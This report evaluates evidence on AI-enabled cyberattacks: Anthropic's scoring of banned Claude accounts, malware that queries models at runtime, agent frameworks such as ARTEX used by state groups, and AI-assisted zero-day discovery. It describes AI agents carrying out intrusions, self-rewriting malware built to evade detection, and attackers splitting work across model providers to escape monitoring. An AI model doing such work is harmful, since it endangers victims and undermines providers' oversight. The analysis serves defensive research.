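Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

- Threat, up to 35 points, covers the person's intent, apparent skill and attempts to avoid detection, along with other intelligence about them.
- Vulnerability, up to 35 points, covers how far the model could help with the requested harm and which interface the person used. Claude Code and direct access through the API score highest, because they make automation easier.
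- Impact, up to 30 points, covers the actual or potential consequences.

Risk formulas usually multiply such factors, as Murray, Quarks and colleagues do when they estimate expected damage, so the result is zero whenever one factor is zero. Guru and colleagues use the example of someone who has built working malware with Claude but has no known victim. If this person gets 30 points for threat, 25 for vulnerability and 0 for impact, multiplying the points gives zero, while adding them gives 55, well above the study's average of 46.8.

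Adding makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate first. But the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, a drawback acknowledged in the paper. Twice the score doesn't mean twice the expected damage, and a population with higher scores hasn't necessarily done more harm.

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second six months. Almost all of this rise was from low to medium. In the 11 months of data that Verizon received, fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts (at most seven) were high or critical risk.

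A fairly small change in the scores could also have produced the rise. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of about six points would raise the share above the cut-off from 33.5% to 56.1%. The actual spread of scores is unpublished, so the real increase may have been larger or smaller.

They also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That may be true, but a higher share of risky accounts within a selected group isn't evidence of it.

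### Did attackers move to later steps?

Anthropic's summary of the study, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), says that attackers are using AI in "the later, more complex stages" of their operations, and describes a shift from getting into systems to working inside them. Guru and colleagues are more cautious in the full study. They write that the concentration on early steps "remained stable" over the year, that the top techniques didn't change much, and that the median was 16 techniques in both halves. They call the movement towards later steps "subtle".

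The changes they report between the two halves are:

- account discovery, which means finding out what accounts exist on a compromised system: up 8.9%
- automated exfiltration: up 6.2%
- developing capabilities, mostly malware: down 12%
- phishing: down 8.6%

The source doesn't specify whether these are relative changes or percentage points, but the overall picture is similar either way. Developing capabilities appeared in 69% of accounts over the whole year. If the two halves were the same size and the 12% is a relative fall, developing capabilities went from about 73% of accounts to 65%, still far more than lateral movement. There is no figure for the change in lateral movement, but if it had grown by 8.9%, like account discovery, it would have gone from about 6.2% of accounts to 6.8%.

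Some later steps became a little more common, but most attackers still used Claude mainly for preparation. Anthropic's headline describes only the increase. Part of that increase could come from people writing more tools for use inside networks, since the counts don't separate building tools from using them.

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose by two thirds, which is odd given how little the techniques changed. Attackers may have used Claude more intensively for the same techniques, which the counts would not show. Or the increase may have come from how Anthropic found and scored the accounts.

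### How much of the rise comes from the method

Anthropic analysed only the banned accounts that had left enough detail, so the 832 probably include people who worked with Claude for weeks but not people banned after two malicious prompts. This selection could make attackers look busier and more versatile than they usually are. It could also miss careful attackers. Someone who spread a project over many Claude accounts, as ScopeCreep's operator did with ChatGPT, might have left too little detail in each one to be included.

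The paper describes the accounts as a subset but doesn't estimate how the rest differ. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a commentary by a British law firm, adds that the most sophisticated attackers may avoid Claude because Anthropic monitors it. A change in selection during the year would matter most for the trend. If investigators began writing fuller summaries in the second half, the data would show more techniques and more serious consequences even if the attackers hadn't changed.

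Anthropic also got better at detecting misuse during the year, which Guru and colleagues concede may have contributed to the rise. They reply that they also saw more requests for work inside networks, including from people with low or medium skill, and they point to the increases in account discovery and automated exfiltration. This is only partly convincing, because the same detection systems picked up those requests. A new detector for activity inside networks would raise the counts even if the activity had not increased.

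It is possible to work out how large the effect would have to be. In the first half, there were about 0.50 accounts at medium risk or above for every low-risk one (33.5 / 66.5). In the second half there were 1.28 (56.1 / 43.9). If the attackers hadn't changed at all, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at catching the riskier accounts, relative to the low-risk ones:

1.28 / 0.50 = 2.5

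That is a big improvement for six months, so better detection probably doesn't explain the whole rise. But according to Verizon, the number of times an account triggers Anthropic's detection systems is one of the signals in the account's risk rating. Better detectors could therefore find more of the people who behave this way and also give the same behaviour a higher score.

The scoring also affects what the study can show about late steps. Guru and colleagues found that lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, about ten points above the rest. But they also explain that lateral movement and similar techniques carry the most weight in the score, so these accounts would be expected to score higher partly because they used such techniques.

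The authors did test for a different kind of circularity, which is that the riskiest accounts might simply belong to the most skilled people. The score includes technical sophistication, which Claude grades from the person's prompts and use of tools. When the authors removed sophistication and ranked the accounts again, the top six stayed in the same order, and the rank correlation across all 832 was 0.96, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score.

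This is a reasonable answer to the suspicion about skill, but it is less impressive than it looks, because removing a small component from a total rarely changes the ranking much. If the sophistication grades varied about a third as much as the rest of the score and had a correlation of 0.28 with it, the scores with and without those grades would have a correlation of roughly 0.96, whatever the score measured.

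More importantly, the test still gives late steps extra weight. To find out whether lateral movement marks dangerous attackers, Anthropic could remove that weight and compare the scores again. Comparing the accounts by something outside the score, such as confirmed break-ins, would be even better.

Accounts get extra points for using Claude Code or the API, but there was no statistically detectable difference in risk between people who used only the chat window and people who used the other tools. Either the extra points are few, or the chat users made up for them elsewhere. About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, so there may also have been too few other accounts for a reliable comparison.

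### Why a list of techniques misses orchestration

Using a wide range of techniques was a poor sign of a capable attacker in the 832 accounts, although security analysts often treat it as a good one. Anthropic found that the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27.

Guru and colleagues suggest that five years ago, 16 techniques might have indicated a mature, well-resourced operation. If so, AI has given beginners abilities they used to lack. But a single program can cover many techniques, and ScopeCreep's malware alone used at least five. Someone who buys a ready-made password stealer gets a similar list of techniques without knowing how any of them work. Showing that AI widened beginners' range would require a count from comparable beginners who didn't use it.

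The espionage group GTG-1002 is the clearest example of technique counts failing to reflect risk. It received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while dozens of medium-risk accounts had a similar number and several low-risk accounts had more.

An ATT&CK profile records which techniques appeared, but not in what order, how fast, how many times or who decided to use them. A hobbyist who asks Claude to explain 30 techniques over a year would therefore have the same profile as a spy whose harness carries out those 30 against a dozen companies in a week. GTG-1002's advantage was in the order, speed, repetition and decision-making that the profile omits. Guru and colleagues add that Claude adapted its approach when it encountered unfamiliar systems in a victim's cloud.

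Analysts would learn more about orchestration from the number of actions a model takes between two human instructions, the number of targets it works on at once and the time between steps. These measures would also help more in judging whether operator labour is a bottleneck, because they show how many attacks one person can keep going. The paper calls for MITRE to add categories for this behaviour, and Anthropic is discussing it with MITRE.

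Their prediction that the harness will become the main difference between attackers is based largely on this one case. None of the three parts of the score measures orchestration directly, and the investigators already knew about GTG-1002's confirmed break-ins when they scored it. An attacker with an equally good harness but no break-ins yet would presumably have scored lower. Anthropic's later cases partly support the prediction, since the spies, extortionists and hacktivist in its September report all had agents chaining steps together.

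### What Verizon made of the data

Verizon, unlike Anthropic, could compare what attackers asked Claude for with what happened to victims. Of the initial-access techniques that people sought help with, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting software flaws. The summary edition of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) attributes 16% of breaches to phishing, the same as the year before. One might expect that share to have grown if AI had made phishing much more successful.

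Verizon takes this as a sign that AI may not be making phishing against organisations more successful. It suggests that AI helps less experienced groups write competently in the victim's language, but that this may not be enough to fool more people. If so, clumsy language was not the bottleneck that Google's description of AI-written phishing implies.

The inference is plausible but weak, because a share can stay the same while the total grows. If phishing causes 160 out of 1,000 breaches one year and 320 out of 2,000 the next, its share is 16% both times, though the number of phishing breaches has doubled. The two datasets also overlap only partly, since the breaches are from October 2024 to November 2025 and the accounts are from March 2025 to February 2026. Verizon also notes that it wouldn't see any increase in fraud against individuals.

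It also tested whether attackers were using AI for unusual things. MITRE publishes a list of known malware and hacking tools with the techniques each one uses, so Verizon counted how many of them already used each technique that people had asked Claude about. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concludes that, for now, AI mostly automates and scales up methods that defenders already know how to detect. (It adds that this might be out of date by the time anyone reads it.)

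Verizon points out that the test couldn't identify a completely new technique as new, because Anthropic had matched everything to ATT&CK's existing techniques. A technique with 55 known examples also isn't necessarily easy to obtain, because some of those examples are private tools of state hackers. A beginner can't rent those tools, and might gain a lot from a model that writes something similar.

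Even so, the result makes it harder to connect Anthropic's counts with DeepMind's costs. Building tools was both the most expensive phase in the experts' estimates and the step that most people handed to Claude, but this doesn't show that AI has eased the main bottleneck. The experts were estimating the cost of the tools behind attacks like Stuxnet and SolarWinds, while the people in Anthropic's data were mostly asking for help with techniques that dozens of existing programs already used. The expensive kind of tool-building is more likely to be among the rare techniques, which account for fewer than 250 of the 9,897 observations that Verizon examined. Neither company has published how many of those tools worked.

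## Evidence from breached networks, malware and attackers' servers

Anthropic's counts cover what people did with Claude, but mostly not what happened to the victims. Security firms work from captured malware, logs from breached networks and servers that attackers accidentally left unsecured, and have to infer what role an AI model played.

### How investigators recognise a model's work

The best evidence is the attacker's own instructions to the model. Malware that queries a model often contains its prompts, so an analyst who takes the program apart can see which task the attacker gave the model. Attackers' servers can reveal as much. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a server that Google found open to the internet, containing instruction and memory files for AI agents. The directory soon became a dashboard for managing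 more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services.

Logs from a victim's network are weaker evidence. Ordinary scanners and AI agents are both fast, but a scanner sends much the same requests to every target, while an agent adapts to the responses. IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz saw an agent download a web application's code and technical documentation within minutes of first contact. The agent then tried repeatedly to bypass the login. A person might do the same, though probably not as quickly.

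Showing that nobody was supervising is harder. GTG-1002's operators took two to ten minutes to approve the move to exploitation, and a pause of that length in a victim's logs could just as easily be the model working. So when investigators say a step ran without a person, they are relying mostly on its speed or on how the attacker's software was set up.

Totals are also easy to misread. In August 2026 CrowdStrike reported that leads triggered by AI agents had grown 2.5 times as fast as leads triggered by people. But companies' own coding agents can trigger leads too, and a growth rate doesn't show how many leads there were.

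### Malware that queries a model while it runs

Google reported on the table's first four families in November 2025, HONESTCUE in February 2026 and PROMPTSPY in May.

| Malware | What the model does | Used on victims? |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware's own code to avoid detection | No, experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writes commands that collect system information and documents | Yes, in Ukraine |
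| QUIETVAULT | Searches the infected computer for more secrets | Yes |
| PROMPTLOCK | Writes scripts that explore, steal and encrypt files | No, a proof of concept |
| HONESTCUE | Writes code that downloads and runs further malware | Google describes it as an experiment |
| PROMPTSPY | Reads the state of the system and writes commands to suit it | Google's summary names no victims |

PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware that Google saw querying a model in a live operation. The group behind it was APT28, the Russian unit that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard. The malware posed as an image generator. While the victim typed in descriptions of pictures, the program sent two fixed requests to an open-weight Chinese model through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts such models. One was for commands to list the computer's hardware, software and network, and the other for commands to copy office documents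 into one folder. The malware ran whatever commands the model returned and sent the results to the attackers. CrowdStrike, which calls the malware LAMEHUG, also reports that APT28 deployed it.

Querying a model seems to have saved APT28 little or no labour. The requests never changed, so the group could have had the model write the commands once and put them in the program. Leaving them out may have given antivirus software less to recognise, but it also made the malware dependent on an internet connection, a working key (probably a stolen one) and a correct answer every time. Newer samples added ways of hiding their code, so the group evidently didn't think querying a model was enough to avoid detection.

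One version of PROMPTFLUX had Gemini rewrite the entire program every hour to avoid detection. However, the function that would have replaced the old code with the new was switched off in the malware Google examined, and Google judged that PROMPTFLUX couldn't yet compromise a device or network.

GTG-20006's agents tested each rebuilt tool before use, but PROMPTFLUX would rewrite itself on the victim's machine, where nobody checks the result. If 2% (an invented figure) of its hourly rewrites introduced a fatal bug, 62% of infections (0.98^24) would still work after a day and about 3% after a week. The malware also relied on a built-in Gemini key, which Google could cancel. Google disabled the assets connected with the malware.

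The benefit of using a model is clearer in QUIETVAULT, which steals login tokens from software developers and then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for other secrets. A model may recognise a password in a place or format that the author of a fixed script didn't anticipate. The attacker also doesn't need an API key, because the malware uses the victim's own access to the model.

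PROMPTSPY goes further because the model receives information about the machine before generating commands. This could matter inside a network, where attackers constantly run into systems that aren't set up as they expected. Google considers the malware a sign of a shift "toward autonomous attack orchestration", which is a judgement about where malware is heading. To show that the skill bottleneck had eased, Google would need cases in which the model got past an obstacle that would have stopped an ordinary program.

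### Attackers with ready-made frameworks

In the breaches of late 2026, the models mostly ran on attackers' own infrastructure rather than inside malware. Many of the attackers used ARTEX, an offensive agent framework that a developer called Autumn-27 published on GitHub in July 2026. Klein had called the harness the hardest part of the GTG-1002 operation, and ARTEX provided one for free.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* describes how ARTEX AI divides the work of an attack. The operator defines the targets, and one model breaks the job into goals that the software can verify. A planner agent then chooses one small task at a time, and worker agents carry it out with ordinary security-testing tools. The workers add their findings to a shared map of the target, which the planner uses to choose the next task. This continues until the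 agents reach the goal or a preset limit. A reporter agent then writes up how to repeat the attack.

The operator can connect ARTEX to any model. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖”* adds that the framework can switch to another key or provider when one reaches its usage limit. Losing an account may therefore disrupt the attacker much less than it would have disrupted someone working in a single chat window.

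The developer closed the source code on 8 October, but by then GitHub users had made more than 12,000 copies. In November, the Chinese security company ThreatBook claimed ownership of ARTEX and began selling a professional version. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) notes that Microsoft doesn't connect the company with the attacks.

Google's assessment changed quickly that autumn. In September, it reported that it had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets. By 30 October, Google and Mandiant's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) was describing "highly-automated intrusions". Two and a half weeks later, Google reported attackers using or testing several similar frameworks.

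NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* summarises those cases. One actor used CAIRN in intrusion activity against the American aerospace sector. Another scanned organisations in Asia from late August to early October with a platform based on PentAGI. Google also saw experiments with CyberStrikeAI and HexStrike AI. According to ynet's *גוגל*, CyberStrikeAI connects models to more than a hundred existing hacking tools, while PentAGI is meant to help people with little experience. The summaries give the attackers' targets but mention no stolen data, so they are better evidence that attackers are using these tools than that the attacks succeeded.

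*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) also describes attacks that combine automation with familiar methods. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked campaigns in which agents automated intrusions across several platforms. The agents used standard tools and left distinct traces.

Google and Microsoft published more about outcomes in the following cases:

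| Case | What ran without a person | Speed | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft, spring 2026 | Scanning, fixing errors, changing internet addresses | Under six hours from planning to finish | Thousands of stolen credentials |
| Storm-0940, password guessing | Login attempts | Up to 2,900 a minute | No successful logins |
| Storm-0940, ConnectWise customers | Sign-ins with stolen credentials, some work afterwards | More than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes | Hundreds of successful sign-ins |
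| Secrets exposed on GitHub | Search for secrets, access to the cloud, data theft | Five minutes | Data taken from a store of keys and passwords |

In the first case, which Mandiant investigated, a criminal had already broken into a company's cloud and used it as a base for attacking others. The six hours are impressive because they include building the system, but they may leave out part of the preparation. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* mentions that the attacker used preconfigured instruction files as playbooks, which the attacker may have written beforehand or taken from somebody else.

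### ConnectWise and its customers

ConnectWise sells software to companies that manage other companies' IT, so its cloud applications had standing access to many customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. In October 2026, Microsoft blamed a break-in at ConnectWise on Storm-0940, a Chinese state-aligned group active since 2021. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Says Chinese Hackers Used AI Tool To Breach ConnectWise* reports that ConnectWise agreed with the attribution and that China's embassy rejected "smears and attacks" against the country.

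The group tried two ways in, with very different results. Between 10 and 14 October, it guessed passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* gives the total as more than 151,000 failures and no successes, with almost 98% of the activity hitting accounts that were already locked. If that share applies to the whole period, only about 3,000 guesses had any chance of working:

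151,000 × 0.02 = 3,020, or about 9 per account

Trying ten times faster would have caused more lockouts and hardly any more real guesses. Lockouts are a routine defence, and AI did nothing to ease the limit they set.

The attackers' other way in was stolen credentials belonging to ConnectWise's applications, which let them sign in as the application, with no employee involved. They tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants, the separate areas that Microsoft's cloud gives each customer. The security company Huntress found sign-in activity from the attackers' address in almost 1,000 tenants, and more than 300 of those attempts had succeeded.

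The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* quotes Microsoft as saying that the group tried the 2,250 tenants "at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute". However, that was the peak rate of the password guessing, which failed completely. Sign-ins with stolen credentials ran at a little over 50 a minute in the burst that Microsoft timed.

An ordinary program could have done that. Huntress noticed that the attackers went through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which it thought looked like "a script working from a target list". AI may have contributed more after the sign-ins. In some tenants, the attackers explored the user directory, added credentials for later use and changed who held powerful roles. In at least one, an application gave itself the highest administrator role. Microsoft attributes the continued sign-ins to AI agents, but the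 published reports don't distinguish the agents' work from that of scripts or people.

Nobody has published how the attackers stole the application credentials. That theft may well have been the most important step, because it gave the group access to hundreds of tenants that it would otherwise have had to attack one by one. As with the software provider that ShinyHunters affiliates broke into, it would be wrong to attribute the number of victims entirely to AI.

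Microsoft said that most of the group's targeting failed, but that the group gained lasting, privileged access at "many organizations". Microsoft didn't say how many, and it warned that a successful sign-in didn't necessarily mean that anyone had read or taken data.

### Speed compared with human attackers

Microsoft emphasises how fast Storm-0940 worked. In several cases, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*). Anthropic found that the extortionists took almost the same time to turn one stolen developer token into full control of a victim's cloud.

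The three hours in Microsoft's case is fast, but criminals were already working quickly. CrowdStrike put the average time from first access to movement into another system at 29 minutes in 2025, and the shortest at 27 seconds. The comparison isn't exact, because Microsoft counted from before the attackers had any access until they reached a more difficult goal. In the first half of 2026, a criminal group that CrowdStrike calls SNARKY SPIDER went from taking over an account to stealing data in less than five minutes, and CrowdStrike doesn't attribute that theft to an AI agent. The five minutes in Microsoft's GitHub case may therefore be close to what an experienced group can do with a good script.

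AI more plausibly increases how many such attacks can run at once. In three hours, an experienced intruder can work on one victim, or perhaps two. ARTEX can work on many, day and night, and Storm-0940 targeted hundreds of organisations from September onwards. This volume uplift would ease a shortage of operator labour even if no single attack became faster. Microsoft hasn't published how many organisations the group attacked in a comparable earlier period, so the two figures can't be compared.

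Adoption by other groups is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six threat actors that had added the framework to their tools by November, including Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group known for breaking into American telephone companies. Microsoft says they used it to speed up what they already did. CrowdStrike's *Counter Adversary Operations* reports that an unknown actor also used ARTEX to steal data from South Korean financial organisations. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* links the framework to data theft from three American intelligence agencies and to an attack that made the European Commission shut down two applications. Groups with skilled staff presumably wouldn't keep using a tool that wasted their time, but ARTEX had been out for only four months by November,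 so some may still have been trying it out.

### Speed at the price of stealth

Google concluded in November that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", as Infosecurity Magazine quotes it, but that their speed and scale had changed. The frameworks find and exploit simple flaws, write code for a single use, and adjust when something fails. Google also concluded that the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity": they produce a lot of traffic and leave recognisable traces in it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said nearly the same thing a week later.

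ARTEX does not conceal its activity by default. Operators can change its internet addresses and other surface details, but its behaviour is harder to disguise. It sends bursts of varied requests, retries quickly and jumps from one stage of an attack to the next. According to @IT, Microsoft found that fake systems and planted credentials reduced ARTEX's attack traffic and made detection more accurate.

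How much the noise costs depends on how long the attacker needs to stay. If the risk of detection were the same every day, Mandiant's median times of 14 and 122 days would mean a daily risk of about 5% for intruders in general and 0.6% for spies. Now imagine a noisy framework that raises it to 50% a day. A thief who needs three hours would still finish unnoticed about 92% of the time:

0.5^(3/24) = 0.92

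With a 50% chance of staying undetected each day, a spy would last two weeks about once in 16,000 attempts (0.5^14). So the need for stealth hardly limits a quick theft, but it could make a framework like this useless for long-term espionage, unless the spies use it only to get in and then switch to quieter methods.

Storm-0940 seems to have lost some of its access after it was detected. It had planted credentials in a customer's tenant that were valid until 2028, which suggests that it wanted to stay. But Huntress and ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity on 15 October, Microsoft publicly named the group six days later, and ConnectWise isolated the affected connections. ConnectWise warned that isolating them wouldn't remove access the attackers had already gained inside customers' systems, so the group may have kept some access.

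Defenders are more likely to notice noisy attacks, so the agents they detect will be noisier than agents in general. GTG-20006 used agents to keep its malware undetected, and a victim of that group might have seen nothing that suggested AI. Noise is therefore better understood as a property of the public frameworks in their standard form than as a permanent weakness of AI. Google expects future versions to be stealthier.

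### Google's forecast

On 16 November 2026, Google forecast that sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks by AI agents would emerge in three to six months, between mid-February and mid-May 2027. It had reason to expect them soon, because in September it had seen only partial automation, but by November it had found exploit_agent, a system that turned newly published patches into working attacks without human involvement.

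The forecast will be hard to score, because people can disagree about what counts as "sophisticated" and "fully autonomous". A person still chose ARTEX's targets and started it. If choosing the target counts as human involvement, few attacks will qualify; otherwise, some of the October intrusions may have qualified already. A more useful test would be whether investigators can show, from the attacker's records, that nobody intervened between first contact and the theft of data in an intrusion into a well-defended organisation.

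Google also has a commercial interest in the subject. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, John Hultquist says that attackers are still going after known, unfixed problems, and that defenders will have to embrace "agentic defence". The first claim is a reason to trust Google's account, since a company that only wanted to frighten customers would be unlikely to stress how ordinary the methods are. The second doesn't quite follow from the first, because locked accounts stopped 151,000 password guesses without customers needing an AI product.

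### Four groups that left their servers open

CrowdStrike's investigation of October 2026 provides a closer view of the attackers. It covers four groups that had not been publicly reported before and were active between May and August. According to NDTV, all four had left their AI systems accessible on the web, so the researchers could examine the software and see which models it used. kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер* describes the groups one by one:

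- A Spanish- and English-speaking attacker targeted at least 15 medical organisations in Argentina and stole credentials, as well as patient records from at least one victim. One Claude Code agent, the "supervisor", chose the next step from a prepared attack plan, and another carried it out.
- An attacker who probably spoke Chinese targeted government bodies in two countries and companies in Brazil and the United States. This attacker built two systems. In one, Claude Code worked almost independently, and in the other, it distributed tasks among specialised agents.
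- An attacker in Indonesia gave Claude Code more than 800 "skills", or packaged instructions, mostly collected from public GitHub pages. The attacker compromised several Indonesian government domains and some companies' systems.
- A Russian-speaking group stole data on corporate customers from an American supplier of customer-management software and broke into a government domain. A single command started its seven-stage workflow, which left Claude Code to choose how to break in.

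The first two had built sophisticated harnesses, while the other two had less technical expertise, so giving the model more freedom was not a sign of skill. The Russian-speaking group apparently delegated more than the attacker in Argentina, whose agents followed a prepared plan. Writing such a plan requires knowing how an intrusion should go, so attackers without that knowledge have to leave the planning to the model.

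The Indonesian case is useful evidence about skill as a bottleneck because an attacker with limited ability still got into government systems. The model and the borrowed instructions probably supplied much of the knowledge. But the attacker sometimes had to prompt the model manually to keep trying when it met a defence, which takes time but not much expertise. It is unknown how well the compromised domains were protected, or whether the same person could have broken into them with an ordinary scanning tool.

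CrowdStrike expects that within 12 months, even low-skilled attackers will run campaigns on a scale that used to require organised crime or a state. One Indonesian attacker is too little evidence for that forecast, and CrowdStrike sells protection against such campaigns. The way it found the groups also weakens the forecast a little, because people who leave their own servers open are careless and so probably less skilled than average. Finding open servers doesn't show how common such attackers are.

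### Old flaws and older models

None of the four groups depended on a new technique or an unknown flaw. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said they used AI's speed and scale against common, preventable weaknesses. Together with Google's finding about ARTEX and its relatives, this suggests that these attackers had been limited by time rather than by a lack of zero-days, since there were already more known weaknesses than they could try. Daniel Card had made the same argument about GTG-1002.

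If so, the number of badly maintained systems limits how many this kind of attack can breach. Agents can help attackers reach that limit sooner by trying more systems, but each organisation that installs its updates and protects its credentials lowers the limit. Agents help much less when an attacker wants to breach a particular well-run organisation. The evidence can't establish how strict the limit is, since investigators recognise known techniques more readily than new ones.

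The groups used various versions of Claude and DeepSeek's open-weight models, almost always older ones. Meyers attributed the use of older versions mainly to cost, and noted that legitimate customers save money in the same way. Models also differ in what they refuse to do, which gave the groups another reason to combine them.

Economising makes sense when there are plenty of weak targets. As an invented comparison, let an older model cost $20 per target and breach 4% of them, while the newest costs $100 and breaches 6%:

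older model: $20 / 0.04 = $500 per breach

newest model: $100 / 0.06 = $1,667 per breach

Paying for the better model makes sense for an attacker who needs to get into one specific ministry, but an attacker who will take any victim is better off using the older model and attacking more organisations. Model quality can therefore be a bottleneck for targeted attacks while making little difference to opportunistic ones.

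By contrast, Google's September report calls the cost of premium models and computing power one of the "primary barriers" for attackers who want to use AI. Both findings can be true, because high prices may keep attackers from using the best models without keeping them from breaking in. Anthropic's hacking cases are consistent with this, since none involved its most capable models. But nobody has observed the same group using both a top model and a weaker one, so none of this evidence shows which attacks a better model would have made possible.

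### Comparison with the developers' cases

Outside investigators and AI developers mostly agree about attackers' methods. CrowdStrike's *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire* found GTG-1002's techniques "surprisingly conventional" despite the new tempo, and the four groups CrowdStrike itself reported on a year later also used conventional techniques. Investigators and developers also both describe one operator or a small group using a harness to attack many organisations at once.

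Anthropic's and Microsoft's evidence differs most on failed attacks. Anthropic usually had little to say about why a particular attack failed, while Microsoft could count the failed passwords and locked accounts. This makes Microsoft's evidence much better for locating a bottleneck. It shows that a fast attacker made no progress without a valid credential, then entered hundreds of tenants once it had one.

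The developers have a better view of human involvement, because a victim's logs don't show whether someone was watching the ARTEX console and correcting the planner.

Frameworks that work with any model may also reduce how much developers can see. If an attacker starts with Claude, continues with DeepSeek and finishes with a model accessed through a stolen key, each provider sees only part of the attack. The only complete record may be on the attacker's server, where investigators will find it only if the attacker carelessly leaves the server open.

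## Whether AI has made exploits easier to obtain

Most of the intrusions in the earlier cases began with stolen credentials or flaws that already had a fix, but AI could also give attackers exploits they could not otherwise write or buy. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic named the supply of working exploits as one of two constraints that had historically limited attacks, and described "exploit foundries" in which Claude looks for flaws around the clock. But it argued in the same report that the risk is "more pronounced across the cyber kill chain", the whole sequence of attack steps, because AI lets attackers carry out every step faster and with fewer resources.

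The two views are compatible, because exploits can be scarce without being what stops most attackers. A claim that AI has found a zero-day can mean that a model only suspects a flaw after reading the code, that someone has confirmed the flaw by running an exploit on a test copy of the software, or that an attacker has used it to break into a victim's system, which is the only one of the three that directly harms anyone.

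### The zero-day in a two-factor check

On 11 May 2026, Google described the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. Prominent cybercriminals had joined forces to plan a mass exploitation campaign. Their exploit, a script in the programming language Python, bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing systems through a web browser. (Two-factor authentication asks for a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code from a phone.)

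Google based its belief mainly on the script, which contained many explanatory comments, neat help menus and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Criminals have little reason to annotate their own exploits so thoroughly, while models often do so without being asked. Google doesn't think the model was Gemini.

The type of flaw is also consistent with the use of AI. Many automated tools find flaws by feeding a program odd input until it crashes. This flaw caused no crash because it came from the developer's assumption about what to trust, which contradicted the two-factor check. Google argues that models are good at finding such contradictions because they can work out what the developer intended, though they still struggle with the complicated access rules of large companies.

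The comments are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, because a person could have noticed the contradiction and then had a model write the exploit. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) calls this the first confirmed case, which is a stronger claim than Google's "high confidence".

The flaw was real, since a patch now exists, but there is no known victim. Google thinks discovering the exploit may have prevented its use, and SiliconANGLE adds that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered. The exploit also required a valid username and password, so a mass campaign would still have needed many stolen credentials.

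### Students with an exploit foundry

Anthropic's most detailed example of a foundry is GTG-10007, an espionage operation by Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha. Two of them were undergraduates at a school of computer and communication engineering. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for a job in offensive operations at another, QiAnXin.

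The group's workflow loaded the software of network and security appliances into a program that turns machine code back into readable code. Claude reviewed the output and suggested possible flaws, drawing on published exploits and a growing collection of notes. It then wrote an exploit, tested it on a copy of the product in the group's lab and revised it until it worked. The research continued while the operators were away.

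One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network appliances in a single month, but Anthropic doesn't say how many were real. Separate research on a major security product found several previously unknown flaws, which the group confirmed in its lab. The group also had working exploits for several families of appliances, though it is unclear whether these used new or known flaws. It tried to exploit the same kinds of appliances at several government organisations, but Anthropic doesn't mention any success.

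The group stole student records from an education company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. But Anthropic doesn't connect either theft to a zero-day, and it lists weak or stolen credentials and exposed consoles among the ways the operators got in.

At least one of these students was skilled enough to interview for professional hacking jobs, so the case shows little about beginners. It is better evidence about the labour that exploits require. Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind had worried that AI could shorten the months of research behind a zero-day, and this team, which included undergraduates, had such research running day and night.

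### A WordPress flaw that worked on victims

The hacktivist GTG-50029 got further with a new flaw than GTG-10007 is known to have. The flaw was a race condition in the website software WordPress, a mistake that appears only when operations happen in a particular order. It gave the hacktivist an administrator account without a valid password. The hacktivist used Claude to write and debug the exploit and build a test environment in one session. Anthropic found that the exploit worked on at least four victims' websites, but doesn't say whether Claude or the hacktivist first noticed the flaw.

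WordPress is free to download, so making a test copy is easy, whereas GTG-10007 had to decrypt and unpack manufacturers' software before testing anything. This difference may help explain how one person got from a new WordPress flaw to actual victims.

Even so, the exploit accounts for only part of the campaign. If the four websites belonged to different targets, about ten of the hacktivist's 14 known break-ins began some other way.

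### From patch to attack without a person

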